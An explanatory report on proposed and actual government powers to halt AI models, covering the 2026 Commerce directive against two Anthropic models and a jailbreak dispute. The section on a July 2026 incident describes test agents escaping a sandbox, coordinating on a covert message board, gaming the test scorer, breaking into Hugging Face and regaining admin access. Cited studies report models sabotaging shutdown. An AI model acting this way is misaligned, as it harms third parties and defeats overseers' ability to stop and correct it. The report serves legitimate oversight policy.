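# Government powers to halt dangerous AI models and prevent their self-replication: proposals and feasibility

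## What a halt order is and what self-replication means

A halt order is a binding instruction from a public authority to stop the training, release or operation of an AI model, wholly or in part. Lawmakers, researchers and some AI companies have proposed giving governments a standing power to issue such orders against models that behave dangerously. Several of them also want developers to keep models from copying themselves onto other machines, because a halt order works only on copies that somebody can find and switch off. As of early December 2026, no American law gives any authority a dedicated power to issue halt orders, although a directive took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. A new Congress is due in January 2027.

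A halt order can be confused with a pause or a withdrawal. A pause is a temporary stop to training or release, which a company can choose without government involvement. A withdrawal takes a released model off the market or ends its users' access to it.

### How a model comes to exist and to run

Developers make a model by training it. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) describes training as making quintillions or more small adjustments to the parameters of an enormous circuit, which gradually improve its performance on a vast body of data. The finished parameters, called weights, are stored as a file of numbers, with 175 billion of them for the ChatGPT model of the time. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

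*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It puts the cost of creating the most advanced models of 2023 at tens of millions of dollars. Running a trained model to produce outputs, called inference, costs far less than training it. Many more people could therefore afford to misuse such a model than to build one, though they would still need advanced hardware, usually rented through the cloud.

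An agent is a model connected to software tools so it can carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Turning a model into an agent takes little work. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) notes that people quickly adapted GPT-4, which was not autonomous, to browse the web, run chemistry experiments and operate other AI models. For a regulator, this means a safety finding about a set of weights can go out of date when someone attaches a new tool, even if the weights never change.

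A law also has to specify which models it covers, usually with a compute threshold: an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that 10^26 FLOP would capture models bigger than perhaps any that existed in 2023. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take 10^25 in a little over two years, and models that lawmakers meant to cover will fall below the threshold.

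### Five things an order can stop

"Shutting down a model" can mean at least five different acts, and an order aimed at one of them may leave the others going.

| What the order stops | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|
| A training run | Earlier models, and versions of the weights saved during the run |
| Internal use by the developer | The weights themselves, and any service already open to customers |
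| A release | The developer's own use of the model, and the risk of theft |
| A model already in service | The weights, and any copies that other people hold |
| Possession of the weights | Copies unknown to the authority, and the know-how to train the model again |

Anderljung and colleagues doubted that it would be enough to control AI models at release, the familiar approach for products such as medicines, which a company may not sell until they have passed tests. Developers use models internally and try them out on contract workers well before launch, so a model can have large effects while it is still officially in development, and thieves can steal the weights at that stage too. Control at release also comes too early to catch some dangers, because users keep finding abilities that the developer's tests missed.

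Possession is the hardest of the five for a halt order to reach. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its LLaMA model. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, people had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. An order to Meta at that point could have stopped only Meta's own distribution. The same is true of any open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download and run.

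### Self-replication

A model replicates itself when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human approval. A working copy needs the weights, the software that runs them, and a machine powerful enough to run them. A model has not replicated if it only writes a plan for copying itself or moves its weights to a disk where nothing runs them.

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's systems, whether by people or by the model itself. It can happen without self-replication, as when a thief copies the file without the model's involvement. An agent built on an open-weight model could also self-replicate without exfiltration by installing itself on a second server, because the weights are already public. An agent that starts extra sessions of itself on its developer's servers is a much more ordinary case. This may multiply its activity many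 times over and break the developer's rules, but the weights stay where they were and the developer can still, in principle, cut off every session.

The difference matters to a regulator because a halt order binds the holder of known copies. A developer that receives one can stop its own servers and ask its cloud providers to do the same. If a copy is running on a hijacked computer abroad, no holder has received the order, and the authority may not know the copy exists. Bengio and colleagues compare self-replicating AI to computer worms, which have long spread and avoided detection, and warn that future systems might copy themselves across server networks to escape human intervention. That would be one route to loss of control, which ASIS International, summarising the International AI Safety Report 2026, describes as a hypothesised situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond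 anyone's control.

### Where the proposals came from

In this literature, a halt order first appears as a penalty for companies. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, reporting duties and a supervisory authority to enforce them. The authority could bar the worst offenders from the market, such as a company that repeatedly releases models useful to cybercriminals, with damage in the billions of dollars, while ignoring a regulator's explicit instructions. They also considered requiring a licence, which the authority could revoke, to deploy a frontier model and possibly to develop one. They thought only the highest-risk activities would justify licensing, and warned that rules written too early might lock in poor standards. A summary with the same title, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, left open whether licensing was yet warranted or feasible.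 Some of the paper's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the summary called suspicion on that account healthy.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed that a system's behavior should trigger a halt. He testified before a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). In his opening statement, transcribed in *AI Regulation* (Russell, 2023), he asked for a kill switch and a duty to use it on any system that hacks into other machines or copies itself. His written testimony said that a system that replicates itself or infiltrates other computers should be removed from the market immediately, possibly with fines for the provider. It also proposed a "termination obligation", an idea Russell took from guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Providers would have to build in a demonstrably effective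 way to end a system's operation, including that of any copies or active software it had created, and use it when they detected conditions such as self-replication.

Russell based the rule on behaviours because nobody could write down a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk, whereas an investigator can observe self-replication. He expected developers to object that they could not reliably prevent such behaviour, and replied that this was no excuse, since the rule would push them to do the missing research. The rule is weakest where it extends to copies, because a provider can hardly terminate a copy it cannot locate. Russell thought it essentially impossible to police the spread of software, and suggested looking instead to hardware that refuses to run programs without proof of safety.

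What should the other developers do when one of them finds a dangerous capability? Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a paper of 30 September 2023 from the Centre for the Governance of AI, answered with a scheme in five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training it, along with the development and deployment of similar models and the publication of related research.
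3. Other developers receive notice and pause their own similar work.
4. During the pause the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and puts safeguards in place, with help from outside auditors where needed.
5. Work resumes only once the model meets a safety threshold, which might sensibly be stricter than the one that set off the pause.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in service, which they could not do if they had published the weights. Alaga and Schuett sketched four versions, in which pausing depends on public pressure alone, a contract between developers, a shared auditor with power to call a pause, or a legal duty. Only the legal duty is a halt order in the sense used here, because a regulator supervises the investigation, can impose fines, and decides on the auditor's advice when work may restart. They thought the shared auditor was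 the best compromise for now, but that the law should eventually require pausing. In a survey of 51 specialists that they cite, 93% agreed that a laboratory should pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

The difficulties Alaga and Schuett list recur in nearly every later bill. They set no danger threshold and no measure of when two models are "similar", and left both for further research. Companies might train models to pass the tests, or deploy a version other than the one the auditor saw. A leading company could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, and an agreement among competitors to stop work might breach antitrust law in the United States and the European Union. If developers keep improving their algorithms during the pause, capabilities could jump when it ends. Alaga and Schuett thought the fear that China would catch up was overblown,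 partly because they saw little incentive for Chinese companies to build frontier language models, a judgment that now looks wrong.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes an emergency "kill switch" with three parts: monitoring to detect rising risk, an alarm that quickly reaches the responsible officials, and a response in which regulators halt development or withdraw a deployed model. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, first posted the paper in October 2023, ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit, and has since revised it. He wanted regulators to rehearse the response and time how long they need to stop a training run or cut off access. These drills are the most practical element of the paper, since a legal power to halt a model does not ensure that anyone can exercise it within hours. They are part of a far larger plan, in which an international body would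 be the only permitted developer of the most advanced AI and training would be capped worldwide at 10^24 FLOP, roughly the scale of ChatGPT.

Scientists from China and the West met in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024 for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The signatories of the resulting statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* rules out systems able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". This is wider than Russell's rule in two ways. It covers building new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies, and it applies to what a system is able to do, so a model could cross the line in a laboratory test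 without having escaped.

The statement created no power to enforce the red lines. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic. IDAIS's follow-up, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, came closer to regulation. It would require developers to demonstrate to their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross such lines. By March 2025, the World Economic Forum (2025) had listed unauthorised self-replication among its examples of "behavioural red lines".

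The best-known call for a power to halt appeared in the final version of a paper by Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors, published in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024. The paper says that for exceptionally capable future systems, such as autonomous ones that could circumvent human control, governments must be prepared to "halt their development and deployment in response to worrying capabilities" until adequate protections are ready. It lists this power with licensing, access controls and security against state hackers as capacities that governments should start building at once. Because tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, the paper calls for large safety margins and puts the burden of proof on developers.

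ControlAI later turned these ideas into a plan for a national regulator in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated briefing written after the Seoul AI summit of 2024. It proposes three licences. Developers would need one to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, and their application would have to include shutdown procedures. Data centres and cloud providers above 10^17 FLOP per second would need another, and would have to track hardware and verify who rents it (a know-your-customer rule). The third would cover applications built on a licensed model. A data centre running at 10^17 FLOP per second would take about three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the second licence would extend to sites much too small for frontier training, where someone might still run a copy of a model.

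An AI Safety Board could order the shutdown of models or applications, and the regulator could revoke licences, delete systems and pursue criminal charges against developers. Some prohibitions would apply even to models below the compute thresholds. The summary of the regulator's mandate mentions "unauthorised replication", but the detailed list of bans does not. The closest item on that list is a ban on systems able to escape their designated environment. This is loose drafting for a power that includes deleting a company's product. The briefing also sets no condition for lifting a shutdown.

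*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes the "Off Switch", the technical and legal capacity to stop AI systems, from a "Halt", the decision to use that capacity for a worldwide moratorium. A government can want an Off Switch without having decided whether to support a Halt. It must still settle four questions about any such power.

Designing a halt power means deciding who may use it, what evidence they need, how the order takes effect and on which of the model's copies, and when the halt ends. The power could belong to the developer, a regulator, a minister or a court, and the choice affects both speed and the risk of abuse. A failed test can justify a halt before any harm occurs, but companies will dispute what it proves. An actual break-out is harder to dispute but may come too late. If nobody has defined what would count as safe enough, a temporary order can turn into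 a ban. An order that expires on a fixed date may lapse before the fault in the model is fixed.

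## The June 2026 directive that took two Anthropic models offline

The closest the United States has come to issuing a halt order is a letter about exports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent on 12 June 2026 to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The letter barred foreigners from using two of the models. Within five hours, Anthropic had switched off both for all customers, including Americans. The public version did not return until 1 July.

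### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. In the worst case, a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) might therefore give any Fable 5 user the abilities Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

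On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) draws on sources from both sides to describe what followed. At least five other companies also called officials that night and the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying without success to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The models were still running when the deadline passed.

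The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The government never published it, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes the main sentence. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement applied "until further notice", covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and carried criminal and civil penalties for violations. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

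The letter did not bar Americans from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Commerce may have wanted this wider shutdown. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites an American official as saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night when he realised the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the department used a power over foreign access to obtain a domestic shutdown that export law does not let it order.

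The episode showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model, one that runs only on servers under its control, within an evening, even when the model has hundreds of millions of users and also reaches customers through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. It helped that Anthropic obeyed, that it had never released the weights, and that older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available as a fallback for businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software. An order against all of a developer's models would be much more disruptive.

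### The disputed evidence

The letter gave no reason for the restriction, so the government's case has to be pieced together from officials' other statements. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or pull the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out this account beside the company's. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he credited such assessments to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. As reported, he did not say what CAISI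 had found.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later ran the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

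These tests come from an interested party, but Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings. If she is right, the shutdown removed little that an attacker could not get elsewhere, including from a Chinese model that a letter to Anthropic could not restrict.

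One official answered, in comments to Axios, that no other model passed the bar that Mythos had set. That argument makes sense even if the demonstration was trivial, because officials were worried about the model behind the safeguards. The disagreement is about whether a small hole in the safeguards is a sign of larger ones. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but it expected somebody to find one eventually. A government that waits for that discovery may act too late, but Anthropic objected that acting on any narrow jailbreak would halt essentially all new releases of frontier models.

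Outsiders could not judge which danger was nearer without access to the government's tests. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask for them. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, also asked whether Commerce had held other developers' models to the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix any problems before the order.

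### How the models came back

The same letter asked what would end the restriction and who would decide. Lutnick had told Anthropic how to apply for a licence but had set no condition for lifting the requirement, so the two sides negotiated one. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to the official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected the first set of changes there as inadequate.

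Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for that model, but left Fable 5 barred. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it also had few users, and the government knew who they were. Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

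The settlement depended on a new classifier. Anthropic said it blocked the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time, but admitted that it would also block harmless coding requests more often. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the official's account of inadequate fixes. The classifier addresses one known vulnerability, so its success rate is little evidence of how well it would stop a different jailbreak.

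In *The Law of Stop*, a study of powers to interrupt AI systems, law professor Perez (2026) finds the restoration instructive because it went in stages and depended on evidence, which existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. That is fair, but no agency wrote down a standard that the next developer could plan around. The order of events also suggests that Commerce could have begun by limiting the models to known users and kept the complete stop in reserve. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues more generally that the government has no proportionate remedies and so uses blunt ones.

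Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on four things:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could discover it

A halt law could use such a scale to decide both when to halt a model and when to let it return, although the companies writing the scale are the ones the law would bind. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, along with staff and computing power for testing. On the night of the shutdown, it had said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process, and it later drafted its own bill.

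### What export control can and cannot stop

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has often sent such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They take effect immediately and require no public rulemaking. Kessler told the House committee that they also require no sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Skipping these steps helps in an emergency, but it also removes most of the checks on a mistaken order.

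The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that risk reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither obviously supports barring a Canadian programmer in Toronto, or a French engineer at Anthropic's own offices, from accessing the models.

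A second difficulty is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might control:

| What is controlled | How well export law fits | Whom the control would reach |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Best, since they are the technology itself | Foreign staff who handle them, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Arguable, if the output is information needed to build or use a controlled item | Foreign users who receive such outputs |
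| Any access to the running model | Weakest | Every foreign user |

The directive targeted the last of these. Yet the export-control bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and in January 2026 the House passed a Remote Access Security Act to supply the missing power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's most likely reply, that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay finds this unpersuasive because the same regulations exempt compiled software from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, although people can reverse-engineer that too. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that Commerce had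 exceeded its authority.

Even a lawful export control would leave most of a developer's activity unrestricted. It does not stop a training run, and American citizens and permanent residents can still use the model, as can the developer's eligible staff internally. A company able to verify nationality could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans on the night of 12 June, and any developer that builds such a check will reduce the effect of the next directive of this kind. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely disseminated, so they are poorly suited to controlling an open-weight model after release.

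### GPT-5.6 and Executive Order 14,409

OpenAI also held back a model in those weeks, though it received no such letter. It showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The general release followed in July. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements dating from August 2024 and describes OpenAI as complying under protest. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the company called such reviews unsustainable. The delay was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the government act against a competitor that refused.

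The formal policy at the time was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing one source, that a ban on foreign nationals working on such models came up in early discussions of the order but never reached a draft.

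Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials nevertheless complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. The complaint is weak because the order imposed no duty on developers, and it was a week old when Fable 5 came out, so nobody could have given 30 days' notice under it. Anthropic had also told the government about the planned release several times without hearing an objection, according to a source close to the company.

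Since June the scheme has remained formally voluntary but has worked largely as a requirement. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". One person familiar with the June events called the result a "de-facto licensing regime", though it has no published criteria and no way to appeal.

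### Other laws that could be stretched

Other federal statutes might be used for the same purpose. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveyed them for the Institute for Law & AI and concluded that existing law could not support a complete system of tracking and licensing. Ordering a halt is a narrower task, but the statutes are not much better suited to it.

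| Law | What it allows | Main weakness as a halt power |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Demanding information from industry, prioritising contracts and allocating resources for national defence | Congress wrote it to get things made |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Economic sanctions in a declared emergency | It needs a foreign connection and exempts "informational materials" |
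| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Seizing or shutting down electronic devices, possibly including servers, in a national emergency | It acts on machines, so other users of the same servers would lose service |
| Federal Trade Commission consumer protection | Acting against unfair or deceptive business practices | A dangerous model need not deceive any consumer |
| Conditions on federal contracts | Requiring suppliers to follow safety rules | A developer can give up the contract and keep the model running |

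The Defense Production Act is more useful for gathering evidence than for stopping anything. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to make developers report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and their safety tests. Critics objected that the Act covers production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues doubted that this argument worked against a reporting duty, but it would be much stronger against an order to stop. The President might try to deprive a training run of computing capacity by allocating that capacity to defence work, which would be a new and indirect use of the Act. When Bullock and colleagues wrote, the Act was due to expire in September 2025, so any use now depends on renewal.

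IEEPA handles remote access better than export law, since American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the exemption for informational materials might protect a model's answers, as Legion argues in its lawsuit, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that the sanctions office has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Section 606(c) comes closest to a power to switch a model off. It could apply to a training run or a purely domestic service, whatever the users' nationality. Bullock and colleagues thought the government was unlikely to use it, and using it would be an extreme response to a fault in one model.

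The government had already tried to use its buying power against Anthropic. In February and March 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, it designated the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. These measures targeted the company's income but left its models running. In August, Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that a federal judge in California had found them "illegal and baseless", while a narrower case continued in Washington. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the administrative record the government had submitted for its actions "slim".

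## The Hugging Face intrusion and what it took to stop the agents

In July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences. For nine days nobody knew whose agents they were, whereas in June the Commerce Department had known which company to write to and which models to name. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack.

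### From the first warnings to the last shutdown

OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the test to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet and the company's other systems. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that drove most of the intrusion. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, so a scheme for checking models before release, like the one in Executive Order 14409, would have missed it.

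Two investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack that the agents organised over several days on a message board they had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the report, adds that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

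The investigators relied on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI could redact their text. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving each other messages on a shared internal service. Around 26 May an OpenAI team notices this, along with some forbidden internet access. |
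| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | The shared service has failed. Staff discover that agents had taken control of it, take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests, and within a day agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them. |
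| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | An alert in OpenAI's own systems leads staff to investigate the test again. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and begins shutting them down. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public. |
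| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the research model. |

OpenAI could have stopped the test before the attack, and it had evidence that something was wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of them could, in hindsight, have prompted an earlier response. Its incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. A government power to halt the test would have made no difference on 27 June unless someone had also been required to report the alert.

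Hugging Face knew an attack was under way but could not tell who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still did not know which model was behind them. It had also gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But on 16 July, an official with full power to halt a model would not have known where to send the order.

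OpenAI found the connection partly by luck, four days after that disclosure and seven days after the intrusion ended. The alert of 19 July concerned separate activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure, and staff investigating it found stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

OpenAI's account of the intrusion does not mention any agent copying its own weights. The agents ran commands on other companies' machines, but there is no sign that the models producing those commands left OpenAI's control. The episode was therefore not self-replication, and OpenAI could end it by shutting down its own systems.

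Even so, the shutdown took nine days. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 folders of the kind the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, and had locked away its weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference on the research model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down another saved version it had overlooked. An outside authority would have had even more trouble confirming that everything was off, so a halt order needs to come with a duty to keep an inventory of every version of a model.

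Stopping the agents also left keys and code from their activity in place. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found these and used them to regain administrator access.

### Where a running agent can be stopped

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the House introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI. An agent has no single switch, however. As Perez explains, a model asked to send an email produces only a request, and a separate program with access to the email account does the sending. That program is ordinary software. Its owner can stop it by cancelling a password or closing a connection, whatever the model produces. Perez identifies six sites at which someone could interrupt an agent:

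| Site | Who usually controls it | What a stop achieves | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | The model produces nothing further | Instructions it has already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The company using the agent | The agent loses a tool | The program, which may retry or find another tool |
| The server running the program | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider | The program shuts down | The model, for everyone else who uses it; someone can also restart the program elsewhere |
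| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The model answers no requests | The program, with actions already under way |
| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Access to processors ends | Chips already sold, since export controls cover buying them and not running them |
| The power supply | The utility or data centre | The machines go dark | Anything the agent has set in motion on other machines |

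OpenAI was in an unusually good position to stop its agents. It had built the models, designed the test and run both in its own research environment, so it could act at the first four sites without asking anyone's permission. A business that uses an agent may get the model from one company and rent servers from a second, while the agent works through accounts at several more. Each company can then stop only its own part. Hugging Face controlled none of the six sites, so it could only shut the agents out of its own systems, while OpenAI's tests continued for another week.

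Perez notes that the July incident also exposed a site missing from the list, the channel the agents used to communicate. Closing it would have made it much harder for hundreds of agents to share stolen credentials and divide up the work, though it would not have stopped any one agent.

Stopping an agent at any of these sites does not undo what it has already done, such as sending messages, making payments or changing records. In July that included downloading four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Cutting the power can also destroy the logs investigators need. OpenAI recognised the connection to Hugging Face in files that its staff had preserved, and a crude shutdown might have destroyed that evidence. None of the laws Perez surveyed covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

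Experiments suggest that simply telling an agent to stop is unreliable. Perez cites a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to outrank a user's, made most models more likely to resist. These situations were artificial, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%. Agents can also be too obedient. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A shutdown therefore has to work without the agent's cooperation, and whoever carries it out has to check who gave the order.

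### What has stopped harmful AI systems so far

To see how often anyone stops a harmful system, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the classification rules and applied them to the other 1,400, then discarded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident, and Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure set in advance.

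In 972 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. These include incidents in which the system was stopped only after the harm was over. In 2016, for example, a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one running into a small child.

Of the 241 systems that were stopped, companies withdrew 76 of their own, government agencies halted 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Built-in technical cutoffs stopped only 32. Institutions were also behind the best-known stops, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its Tay chatbot within a day of its launch and the American grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX.

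Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972 cases. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. This supports giving somebody the power to order a halt, at least for harms such as fraud or biased risk scores.

The pattern reverses for agentic systems, where technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 cases. A law that only granted authority would have achieved little in those cases, so Perez also wants to require each company to maintain the means of stopping the part it controls. But 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents like OpenAI's. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence about cars that failed to detect a hazard than about frontier models.

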